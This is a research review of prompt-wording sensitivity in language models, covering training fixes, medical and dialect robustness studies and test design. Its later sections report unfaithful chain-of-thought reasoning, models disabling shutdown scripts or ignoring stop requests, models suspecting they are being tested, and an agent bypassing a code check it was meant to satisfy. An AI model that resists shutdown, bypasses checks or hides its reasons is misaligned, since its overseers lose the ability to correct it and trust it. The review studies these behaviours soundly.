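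Putting all of a question's templates in the same batch worked less well than using one template per batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute this to conflicting gradients. For 57% to 64% of the model's parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs. However, the templates agreed much more than chance would predict, since five templates with random gradient signs would disagree on 94% of parameters ($1 - 2/2^5$). The gradients' average cosine similarity was 0.54.

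### Merging the gradients

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tries to remove this conflict by adapting two techniques for merging separately trained models. It trains only one model, though, and merges the gradients from different templates at each training step. The more accurate of its two methods, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each template, and set the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
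2. For each parameter, add up the templates' gradients and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the gradients with the same sign as the total.

If three templates have gradients of 3, 2 and −1 for a parameter, the ordinary average is 1.33. Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and averages the other two to get 2.5.

The table shows how much a question's score varied across templates, counting only questions that the model answered acceptably under at least one template. The figures are variances, so they can be at most 0.25.

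| Training method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.149 | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| All templates in each batch, ordinary average | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| All templates in each batch, Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.034 |

Compared with ordinary averaging, Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance on the two small models and lowered their average scores by less than one point. On the 8-billion-parameter models, most of the advantage disappeared. The thesis suggests that this is because they were trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters. Only the larger models were trained this way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

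The size of the reduction also depends on the scoring method. When the thesis instead used the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer, the variance fell only from 0.170 to 0.151 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen3-0.6B. Prompt-TIES may therefore have stabilized what the models wrote more than which option had the highest likelihood.

Stable answers can also be wrong. The thesis examined six questions on which the model trained with shuffled templates was especially unstable. The Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

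### How many templates does training need?

Training on more templates generally helped, with diminishing returns. For Qwen3-0.6B, the worst-template score in the thesis was 0.379 with one training template per dataset, 0.392 with three and 0.452 with all of them (about six on average). The best way to arrange the templates is less clear. The thesis recommends shuffling them at random, while Sadrieh and Štefánik found that using one template per batch gave the most reliable gains on the worst template.

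Training on a single template doesn't always make a model depend on it, so some models may not need varied templates. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models on a narrow task, drawing random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt, always with the same template. It then tested them on prompts that put the numbers in a different format, turned the request into a question or added an irrelevant sentence about the weather. On four models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, these changes barely affected the results.

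### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

Worked examples in the prompt can replace some of this training if the model is already capable. Sadrieh and Štefánik gave the untrained base models four examples and compared their scores with those of the trained versions. The table shows average scores across all templates.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.051 | 0.434 |
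| Base model with four examples | 0.192 | 0.660 |
| Trained on one template per dataset | 0.479 | 0.634 |

For Qwen3-8B, the best multi-template training raised the average only slightly further, to 0.673. On the worst template, the model scored 0.469 with the four examples in the prompt and between 0.477 and 0.485 with the multi-template methods. Adding the examples therefore gave nearly the same result without any training, but it makes every later request longer and more expensive.

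Calibration corrects for a template's built-in preferences. One version, which the thesis describes in its review of earlier work, sends the model the template with "N/A" in place of the question. Suppose the model then gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. The prompt contains no question, so this preference can't come from one. If the real question leads to 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, dividing by the first pair of probabilities gives 0.92 and 1.13, so the corrected answer is B. The tester needs access to the probabilities and has to repeat the correction for each template.

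Averaging over prompts means sending several versions of a request and combining the results. In the renewable-resource example, the average probability across the original prompt, the version with a doubled space and the version with stretched letters was 0.55 for "trees" and 0.32 for "aluminum". The combined answer is therefore "trees", although the version with stretched letters led to "aluminum" on its own.

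If a service returns only text, the tester can ask the question in several wordings and take the majority answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers correctly for 60% of wordings. A majority vote over five randomly chosen wordings is then correct 68% of the time. If the model answers correctly for only 40% of wordings, the vote is correct just 32% of the time. Voting makes answers more stable, but less accurate on questions the model usually gets wrong.

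Averaging can also improve a model's confidence estimates. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested this on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rewordings of each instruction. Averaging the results reduced the gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate in all three groups of tasks, and using more rewordings generally reduced it further.

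The main drawback of using several wordings is that five take about five times as much computation as one. Applications that already sample several answers to each request can avoid most of this extra computation by using a different wording for each sample, which averages out some of both the random variation and the effect of wording.

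## How reliable are applications when users word things differently?

On a benchmark, a reworded prompt that changes the model's answer raises or lowers its score by one mark. In an application, the harm depends on what changed in the answer. A patient loses nothing if a medical chatbot phrases its advice to see a doctor differently, but may go without treatment if the chatbot stops giving that advice. A useful test therefore has to separate changes in the answer's wording from changes in the decision that the user will act on.

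### Medical questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) includes a prompt describing a longtime smoker with a cough and wheezing, for whom the correct diagnosis is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When Alkaeed replaced some terms with synonyms, the model gave the same diagnosis but ignored the required answer format. The model diagnosed pulmonary edema instead when Alkaeed changed the sentence structure.

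The full test used 100 medical exam questions and five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% with synonyms and to 93–95% with new sentence structures, which is milder than the abstract's claim that models "often break down" when the structure changes. The paper also uses "valid" inconsistently, sometimes counting a wrong diagnosis as invalid, so we can't tell how much of the fall is lost accuracy. Some replacements also changed the meaning, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which means listening to the body's sounds.

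In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether typos, spacing and tone in patients' messages change the advice that language models give. They used 61 invented cancer cases and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit, with GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. From each response they extracted three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or referral. They also resampled responses to the unedited messages and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance. The table shows the remaining changes in percentage points.

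| Edit | Home-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Typos and spacing changed these models' decisions, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. The tone results are harder to interpret because Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages with words such as "wow" and "really", and a patient who is "really" tired may be describing a worse symptom.

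A second experiment measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 cases. The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points on written cases and 7.6 in simulated conversations, so the results don't support the paper's claim that conversation amplifies the problem. On written cases, each of the seven edits lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. The edits ranged from swapping the patient's gender to capitalizing the text, so such similar losses could mean that something else also differed between the edited and unedited runs.

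### Comparing models with doctors

Doctors may also react to how a patient writes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on the same three decisions, using 6,232 versions of clinical cases. The physicians annotated about 2,450 of these, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The study treated the majority verdict of three physicians on the unedited case as the correct answer. The tone edits were mild. For example, one changed "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

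GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on unedited cases (91.7% to 90.5%), but its accuracy was 10 points lower on messages edited to have a colorful tone. Part of that drop is because only patients' messages received tone edits, while the unedited set also included exam-style cases. The physicians' accuracy on tests and referrals was also lower on the colorful messages (84.5% compared with 92.1%).

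The paper's other comparison avoids this problem by matching each edited case with its original. It includes only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Visit | Test or referral | All three decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
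| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

The physicians' row is a poor measure of how stable doctors are, because the selection removed the cases on which their verdict changed. The models' rows are more informative, and they differ by a factor of ten. The most stable model, MedGemma, was also the least accurate on unedited cases, at 74.2%.

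The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, edits led models to recommend too little care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and edits often made this worse. A developer can't assume that a model will become more cautious when a message is hard to read.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students and concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style. However, they measured stability with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the edited one. A model that nearly always gives the same answer scores low on this measure, even if its answers never change. For example, a model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and never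 changes an answer scores 0.10, while a student who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes 10% of the answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.35. The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, so their low scores on those questions don't show that they were unstable.

In the same study, when the students read AI-written summaries of simulated consultations instead of the original cases, they recommended home care over 30% more often, while the models' recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have left out important details, in which case the students' reaction was reasonable.

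### The same evidence, a different conclusion

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments. One question in each pair was framed positively, such as "Does X work for Y?", and the other negatively, such as "Does X not work for Y?" Both prompts contained the same summaries of clinical trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each response concluded that the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or that the evidence was uncertain.

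Two responses to the *same* question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for responses to questions with opposite framings. Most of the disagreement therefore came from random sampling or inconsistent judging, and framing added about four percentage points. Some of that increase may be appropriate, because a few of the pairs ask for different things, such as studies showing that a treatment is "good" and studies showing that it is "harmful".

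Changing the framing lowered the embedding similarity between two responses by at most 0.03, so a developer who monitored only text similarity would have missed the change in conclusions. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no measurable difference, perhaps partly because the supplied trial summaries gave the model the same evidence in both cases.

### Questions about beliefs

Researchers also give models political and moral surveys and report what the models "believe". Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, 2026) tested whether these answers are as stable as answers to factual questions when the prompt changes. They ran models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero on three factual tests and three surveys, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They measured consistency as the share of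 prompt versions that produce the most common answer.

| Edit | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| New option labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| New format | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| New option order | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Average of all seven kinds | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The option-order results look too low. A model can't choose the correct option more often than it chooses its most common one, so a consistency of 0.49 means the models got at most 49% of the reordered factual questions right. That would be surprisingly poor for tests that include ARC. The scoring may have compared letters instead of the options they stood for. If a model chose "trees" every time and "trees" moved from A to C, such scoring would count the same choice as a change. Kamal and colleagues describe converting new labels back to the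 original ones, but for reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer. Without this row, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so the gap remains but is smaller.

The survey scale could explain some of the remaining gap. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change, just like a move from "agree" to "disagree". Factual questions rarely have two options as close in meaning as "agree" and "strongly agree".

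Instability across prompt formats is a serious problem for claims about a model's beliefs. Suppose a model agrees that the rich should pay higher taxes when the answer options are lettered but disagrees when they are numbered. A researcher who used only one format would report a left-wing or a right-wing model depending on which one they chose. Neither result describes a view the model holds regardless of format. When we say that a person believes something, we expect at least that relabeling the options won't change their answer.

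Stable answers are also not enough to establish a belief, because a model that agrees with every statement would also agree with "The rich should pay lower taxes". A survey therefore needs reversed statements as well as reworded ones. The annotation experiment described earlier found that people's survey answers depend on wording too, so the reasonable standard is a consistent tendency across many versions rather than identical answers.

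### Grammar, typos and dialect

*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis, tested film recommendations and privacy judgments with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-7B. Its grammar edits apply rules from a database of English varieties, such as dropping "is" from "She is happy". Its typing errors are heavier, with most kinds altering about 60% of the characters in 15% of the words.

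Lacalamita wrote 200 requests for film recommendations, each asking for ten titles. Grammar edits had little effect on the films' average rating on IMDb, a film database. Misplaced spaces raised the average rating of Llama's recommendations by 0.63 points out of 10, and the films had about five times as many user votes. GPT-4o-mini's average rating didn't change significantly, but its films had about 16% more votes. Lacalamita suggests that a model falls back on famous films when it can't read the request. Higher-rated films may not suit the request, since one asked for a "raw" film and no "over-marketed fluff".

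The privacy test used 1,411 questions, such as whether students may share a classmate's attendance record with a librarian. The models rated acceptability on a five-point scale, and a negative shift means the model rated the sharing less acceptable. The table excludes DeepSeek-7B because it failed to give a usable answer to 85% of the unedited questions.

| Edit | GPT-4o-mini, ratings changed | Average shift | Llama 3.2, ratings changed | Average shift |
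|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary "be" dropped | 7.2% | +0.04 | 9.6% | −0.02 |
| Linking verb dropped | 10.6% | +0.06 | 27.7% | +0.44 |
| Misplaced spaces | 42.9% | −0.40 | 90.5% | −2.13 |
| African American English | 41.7% | −0.67 | 78.9% | −1.40 |
| Indian English | 30.5% | +0.23 | 39.7% | +0.35 |
| "Gen Z" slang | 47.8% | −0.51 | 78.7% | −1.43 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialect versions, and some of them changed the question, so the strong bias that the dialect rows seem to show may partly reflect a change in meaning. In the slang version of the librarian example, the classmates "spill the tea" (gossip) about a student's attendance, which is less acceptable than sharing a record. Lacalamita acknowledges that the rewrites may be closer to caricature than to real usage. The grammar rules are more controlled, and they had much smaller effects on GPT-4o-mini.

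### Do some groups get worse answers?

Refusals are the clearest sign of worse service in the thesis. Llama failed to give a usable answer to 0.6% of the questions in African American English and 19% of the standard questions with typing errors. It failed on 45% of the questions with both dialect and typing errors, mostly because it replied with safety warnings instead of a rating. Each question had the same kind of typing error in both versions, so the dialect wording made the failures more common. GPT-4o-mini answered every question in all these conditions.

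In medicine, *The Medium is the Message* reports about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after the researchers added extra spaces. This is a different kind of disparity, because the researchers made the same edit for both groups.

These results make it plausible that people who make more typing errors, including some with motor difficulties or limited English, get worse answers from some models. The evidence about dialect is weaker. In all of these studies, software or a language model simulated the groups' writing. A convincing test would use requests that members of each group wrote themselves, with each group asking for the same things.

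### Graders and agents

Applications increasingly use one model to grade another's output, and style can also affect the grades. Lacalamita cites a study by Mire and colleagues of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The reward models scored text in African American Language lower than equivalent text in Standard American English. Training a model on such scores could push it toward Standard American English.

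A grader that is sensitive to wording can also distort the results of a perturbation test by recording a change of wording as a change of decision. In the framing experiment, inconsistent grading by Gemini could explain some of the disagreement between repeated answers. A developer can measure this by having the grader mark several paraphrases of the same response. If the marks differ, the grader accounts for at least some of the disagreement.

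Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system. Each result becomes part of the next prompt, so one changed step can affect every later step. Suppose an edit has an independent 4% chance of changing the decision at each of 20 steps. The chance that at least one decision changes is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or 56%. The actual risk is lower if the agent can correct its mistakes, and higher if an early change makes later ones more likely.

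The closest evidence is an experiment by Yun and colleagues, in which opposite framings lowered agreement by 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points in four-turn conversations. But the simulated user also added different claims at each turn, such as a friend's good or bad experience with the treatment, so the larger drop isn't due to wording alone.

An agent can often reach the same result through a different sequence of tool calls. For example, an agent that checks a calendar before reading an email may book the same meeting as one that reads the email first. A test should therefore compare the final result, such as the booking, and any step that the user can't undo, such as a payment.

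### Setting a tolerance

The amount of variation that is acceptable in an application has to be based on the harm that a changed decision would cause there. Some papers instead offer general thresholds. Alkaeed, for example, calls any score between 0.9 and 1 "very stable", which could include a medical application that gives the wrong advice to one patient in ten.

Take an application that reads patients' messages and decides whether they need to see a doctor. The developer could proceed as follows:

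1. Define the decision as "visit" or "no visit", and ignore all other differences in the response.
2. Choose the more harmful error, which here is telling someone who needs a visit to stay at home. Unnecessary visits can have a separate, looser tolerance.
3. Set the tolerance before running the test. Suppose clinicians accept at most one extra missed visit per 100 patients who need one.
4. Collect messages from patients who needed a visit, and add the kinds of typos that real users make. Have clinicians check that the edits don't change the medical facts.
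5. Run the unedited and edited versions of each message under the same conditions, alternating between them.

Suppose the developer tests 2,000 messages. The application misses 20 visits with the unedited messages and 36 with the edited ones, and 10 of the missed visits are the same in both. Typos therefore caused 26 new misses and removed 10, for a net increase of 16, or 0.8 percentage points. If $b = 26$ and $c = 10$, the standard error of this difference is

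$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{36 - 16^2/2000}}{2000} \approx 0.003,$$

or 0.3 points. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is $0.8 + 1.645 \times 0.3 \approx 1.3$ points. The application fails the test, because the true increase could be above the tolerance of one point even though the measured increase is below it. An ordinary significance test would ask only whether the increase is above zero, not whether it is within the tolerance.

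The developer should also calculate the sample size in advance. For paired results with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ with 80% power at the 5% level (two-sided) takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

pairs. For the film test, Lacalamita set a threshold of 0.1 rating points in advance and assumed a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives 196 pairs, close to the 200 requests in the study. The formula printed in the thesis has an extra factor of 2, which would give 392, but that version is for two separate groups.

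In the medical example, if the true increase is 0.8 points, the developer would need about 12,000 messages to bring the expected upper limit down to one point. Reducing the effect of typos is probably a better use of the effort. Lacalamita suggests correcting the spelling and asking the user to confirm the corrected text before the model answers. The developer would then repeat the test with new messages and include edits that should change the decision, like the cholesterol edits in the cardiovascular test.

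## What do prompt edits show about why a model acted as it did?

After a model makes a bad decision, a developer can ask it for a reason or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before answering. Either explanation may leave out what caused the decision. The developer can check by removing part of the prompt. If the decision changes, it depended on that part, whether or not the model mentioned it.

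### Hints that the model doesn't mention

The usual experiment has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one, and ask again.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. Their cues included answers suggested by a supposed expert and worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

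Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it also depended on the hint and on how Young graded the reasoning. The table shows this share according to two graders.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword rules, with three judges for unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
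| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question includes an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The graders' results differ most in cases involving the professor's opinion. The keyword rules accepted any mention of the opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. The models apparently often mentioned the opinion without giving it as a reason for their answer.

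Chance also affects these rates. Suppose 6% of a model's answers would change on any second run, spread evenly over the three other options. Then 2% would switch to the hinted option even if the hint had no effect. If 20% switch to that option when the hint is added, about a tenth of those switches are due to chance, and we shouldn't expect the reasoning behind them to mention the hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for this, but Young's rule counts every switch to the hinted option.

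Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reran the Anthropic experiment on thirty models. All thirty still followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly followed such hints any more. Redwood could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 results. R1's measured rate of acknowledging hints was far higher than Chen and colleagues had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but close to theirs when the judge was the older Claude 3 Opus. The 39% may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the model.

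The models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because a model that answers a question wrongly once may solve it on a second try without needing the hint. After Redwood dropped questions that the model got right in any of five attempts without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points.

### Does a missing mention matter?

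A model can easily use a hint that contains the answer without mentioning it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared such hints with ones that require a calculation to find the hinted option. They tested eleven models on science questions that each model could usually answer. For each kind of hint, they measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint.

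With simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. This supports an earlier argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model can't easily hide its use of a hint if it has to write out the calculation. But Dhoot and colleagues note that a model may ignore a complicated hint either because it can't work the hint out or because it is less inclined to use it.

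The models also tended to write out the calculation when they didn't need to. For every model and type of complicated hint, the rate at which the model followed the hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30%, even where the model could find the hinted answer without writing anything down. Models may stop being this open if developers train them against a system that monitors their reasoning.

The figure for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain because, as Redwood points out, OpenAI provides only a summary of its models' reasoning. The model may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

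Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful, because an explanation that gives one real reason and omits another is incomplete rather than made up. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* adds that most safety analyses may not need a complete account, because the reasoning is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. This is a fair objection to calling every omission deceptive, but an omitted reason can still be the one a developer most needs to know.

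Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unstated influences on models' decisions without planting hints in the prompts. Their software proposes features that might affect a decision, edits them, and flags those that change the outcome but don't appear among the model's stated reasons. In tests of seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions, it found unmentioned effects of gender and race, which earlier researchers had identified by hand, and of less obvious features such as Spanish fluency and formal writing.

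### Rewording a shutdown test

Prompt edits are also central to the dispute over whether models resist being shut down. In 2025, Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep receiving problems, for example by disabling the shutdown script. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

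Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction. Palisade concluded that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some models and situations.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) suggested instead that the model's behavior may result from unclear instructions. The prompt tells the model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which instruction takes priority. The two Google DeepMind researchers tested this explanation by rewording the prompt in a similar environment. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

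| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority, and how to do so | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including saving work or submitting answers early, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

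BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication using Palisade's code and definition of resistance. With a system-prompt instruction to allow the shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger test. With wording based on the DeepMind version, it never resisted in 100 runs, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

One of Thorstad's objections was that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. In these results, that was true when the instruction was in the user's message, but o4-mini also resisted when the instruction was in the system prompt.

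Newer models usually stop when asked, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and tested seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5. They used six wordings and gave the models a way to check a digital signature on each request. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. In those conversations, they failed to comply 2.7% of the time after a plain request to stop and 0.3% after a notice that the task had been canceled.

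### Why an edit doesn't reveal a motive

If an edit changes what a model does, the behavior depends on the edited phrase in that setting. An attribution map supports the same kind of conclusion, and neither shows why the phrase matters. Several motives can predict the same results, as they do for the DeepMind test:

| Possible explanation | When shutdown has priority | When shutdown follows the task |
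|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |
| The model avoids shutdown to finish its task, unless told otherwise | Complies | Complies |
| The model avoids shutdown for its own sake, even against instructions | Resists | Resists |
| *Observed result* | *Complied* | *Complied* |

The results are good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but they can't distinguish between the first two explanations. A reader of the DeepMind post argued for the second, that the models recognized shutdown as an obstacle to the task but gave more weight to a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task is much less worrying than a tendency toward self-preservation in every setting, because a developer can control the task and its limits. The two disagree mainly about whether such limits will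 keep working as models improve, which these edits don't test.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the results would also fit a mild preference for survival that instructions override. But behavior that disappears after a rewording is weak evidence of a stable preference, as were the survey answers that changed with the format of the options.

A single edit can also change several things at once. The DeepMind prompt that achieved 100% compliance told the model that the shutdown had priority and that it should keep requesting problems. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which they counted as a failure. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 84% to 100% came from each instruction. A tester could find out by adding each one on its own.

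The signature check in *ShutdownMod* has a similar problem. Without it, the non-compliance rate on one benchmark rose from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B. These large increases may reflect doubts about who sent the request, but the version with the check also added a reminder about it to every request, which may have made the requests harder to overlook. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without the check, the model continued its task without postponing or refusing the shutdown.

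Ignoring an unsigned request can also be the right response. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Claude Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. If the test had included only genuine requests, Gemini would have earned credit for obeying stop requests indiscriminately.

Refusals after a successful check are more informative, because doubt about the sender no longer explains them well. In the real conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Not all non-compliance was resistance, though. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses, the model agreed to stop and gave no reason for delay, but chose the option to postpone.

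### When the edit makes the scene look like a test

A model may also behave differently because an edit makes the prompt look more like a test. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. It did so in 33% of non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one.

Models can still classify a prompt as a test after being told that the situation is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), models told that they were serving real users still classified 15% to 55% of the prompts as tests. Writing the surrounding text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. An edit that makes an instruction more precise could therefore also make it look more like part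 of an experiment.

Baek and colleagues suggest that some models misbehave in tests because they are producing the result that researchers seem to expect. If so, we can't conclude that a model is hiding its goals just because it behaves differently when the prompt contains signs of a test.

The stop request itself can make a conversation look more like a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. For the real developer conversations, adding the stop request and the model's reply raised the average rating from 0.43 to 0.79. These ratings came from outside judges, so they don't show whether the tested models suspected a test.

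### Controls that separate the explanations

One useful control is to replace the suspected cause with neutral text, then remove other possible causes one at a time and together. Aditya and Gerson used this approach on Kimi K2.5 in *Why did my model do that*. They asked the model to improve a funding email, and its files showed that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to investors in 65% of runs.

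| Edit | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance replaced with ordinary business content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible causes removed together | About 3% |

The ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single factor, but the model cited another reason more often. Changing the recipient showed that ethics didn't fully explain the disclosures. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of those to a regulator, who could have acted on an ethical concern.

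Another control is to vary the suspected cause gradually. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which a check stopped Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work because of existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It may have been avoiding work, or it may have misunderstood the instructions.

The model bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked what someone else should do in that situation, it never advised bypassing the check, though it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood. Both results favor the explanation that the model was avoiding work over the explanation that it misunderstood.

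The researchers then tested whether the model would try to hide the bypass. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after bypassing the check. This is some evidence against deliberate concealment, although the model may have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice.

A more general way to check an explanation is to test whether it correctly predicts the effect of a new edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behavior, proposes a cause, and tests it by editing the prompt and collecting 30 responses to each version. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

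Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activations make such predictions more accurate. Another model tried to predict whether each edit would change the behavior, and it was no more accurate with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. Most of the behaviors were simple, so the tools may be more useful for complex ones. But a developer who can rerun the model should test a proposed cause directly, preferably with several edits for which the competing explanations predict different results.
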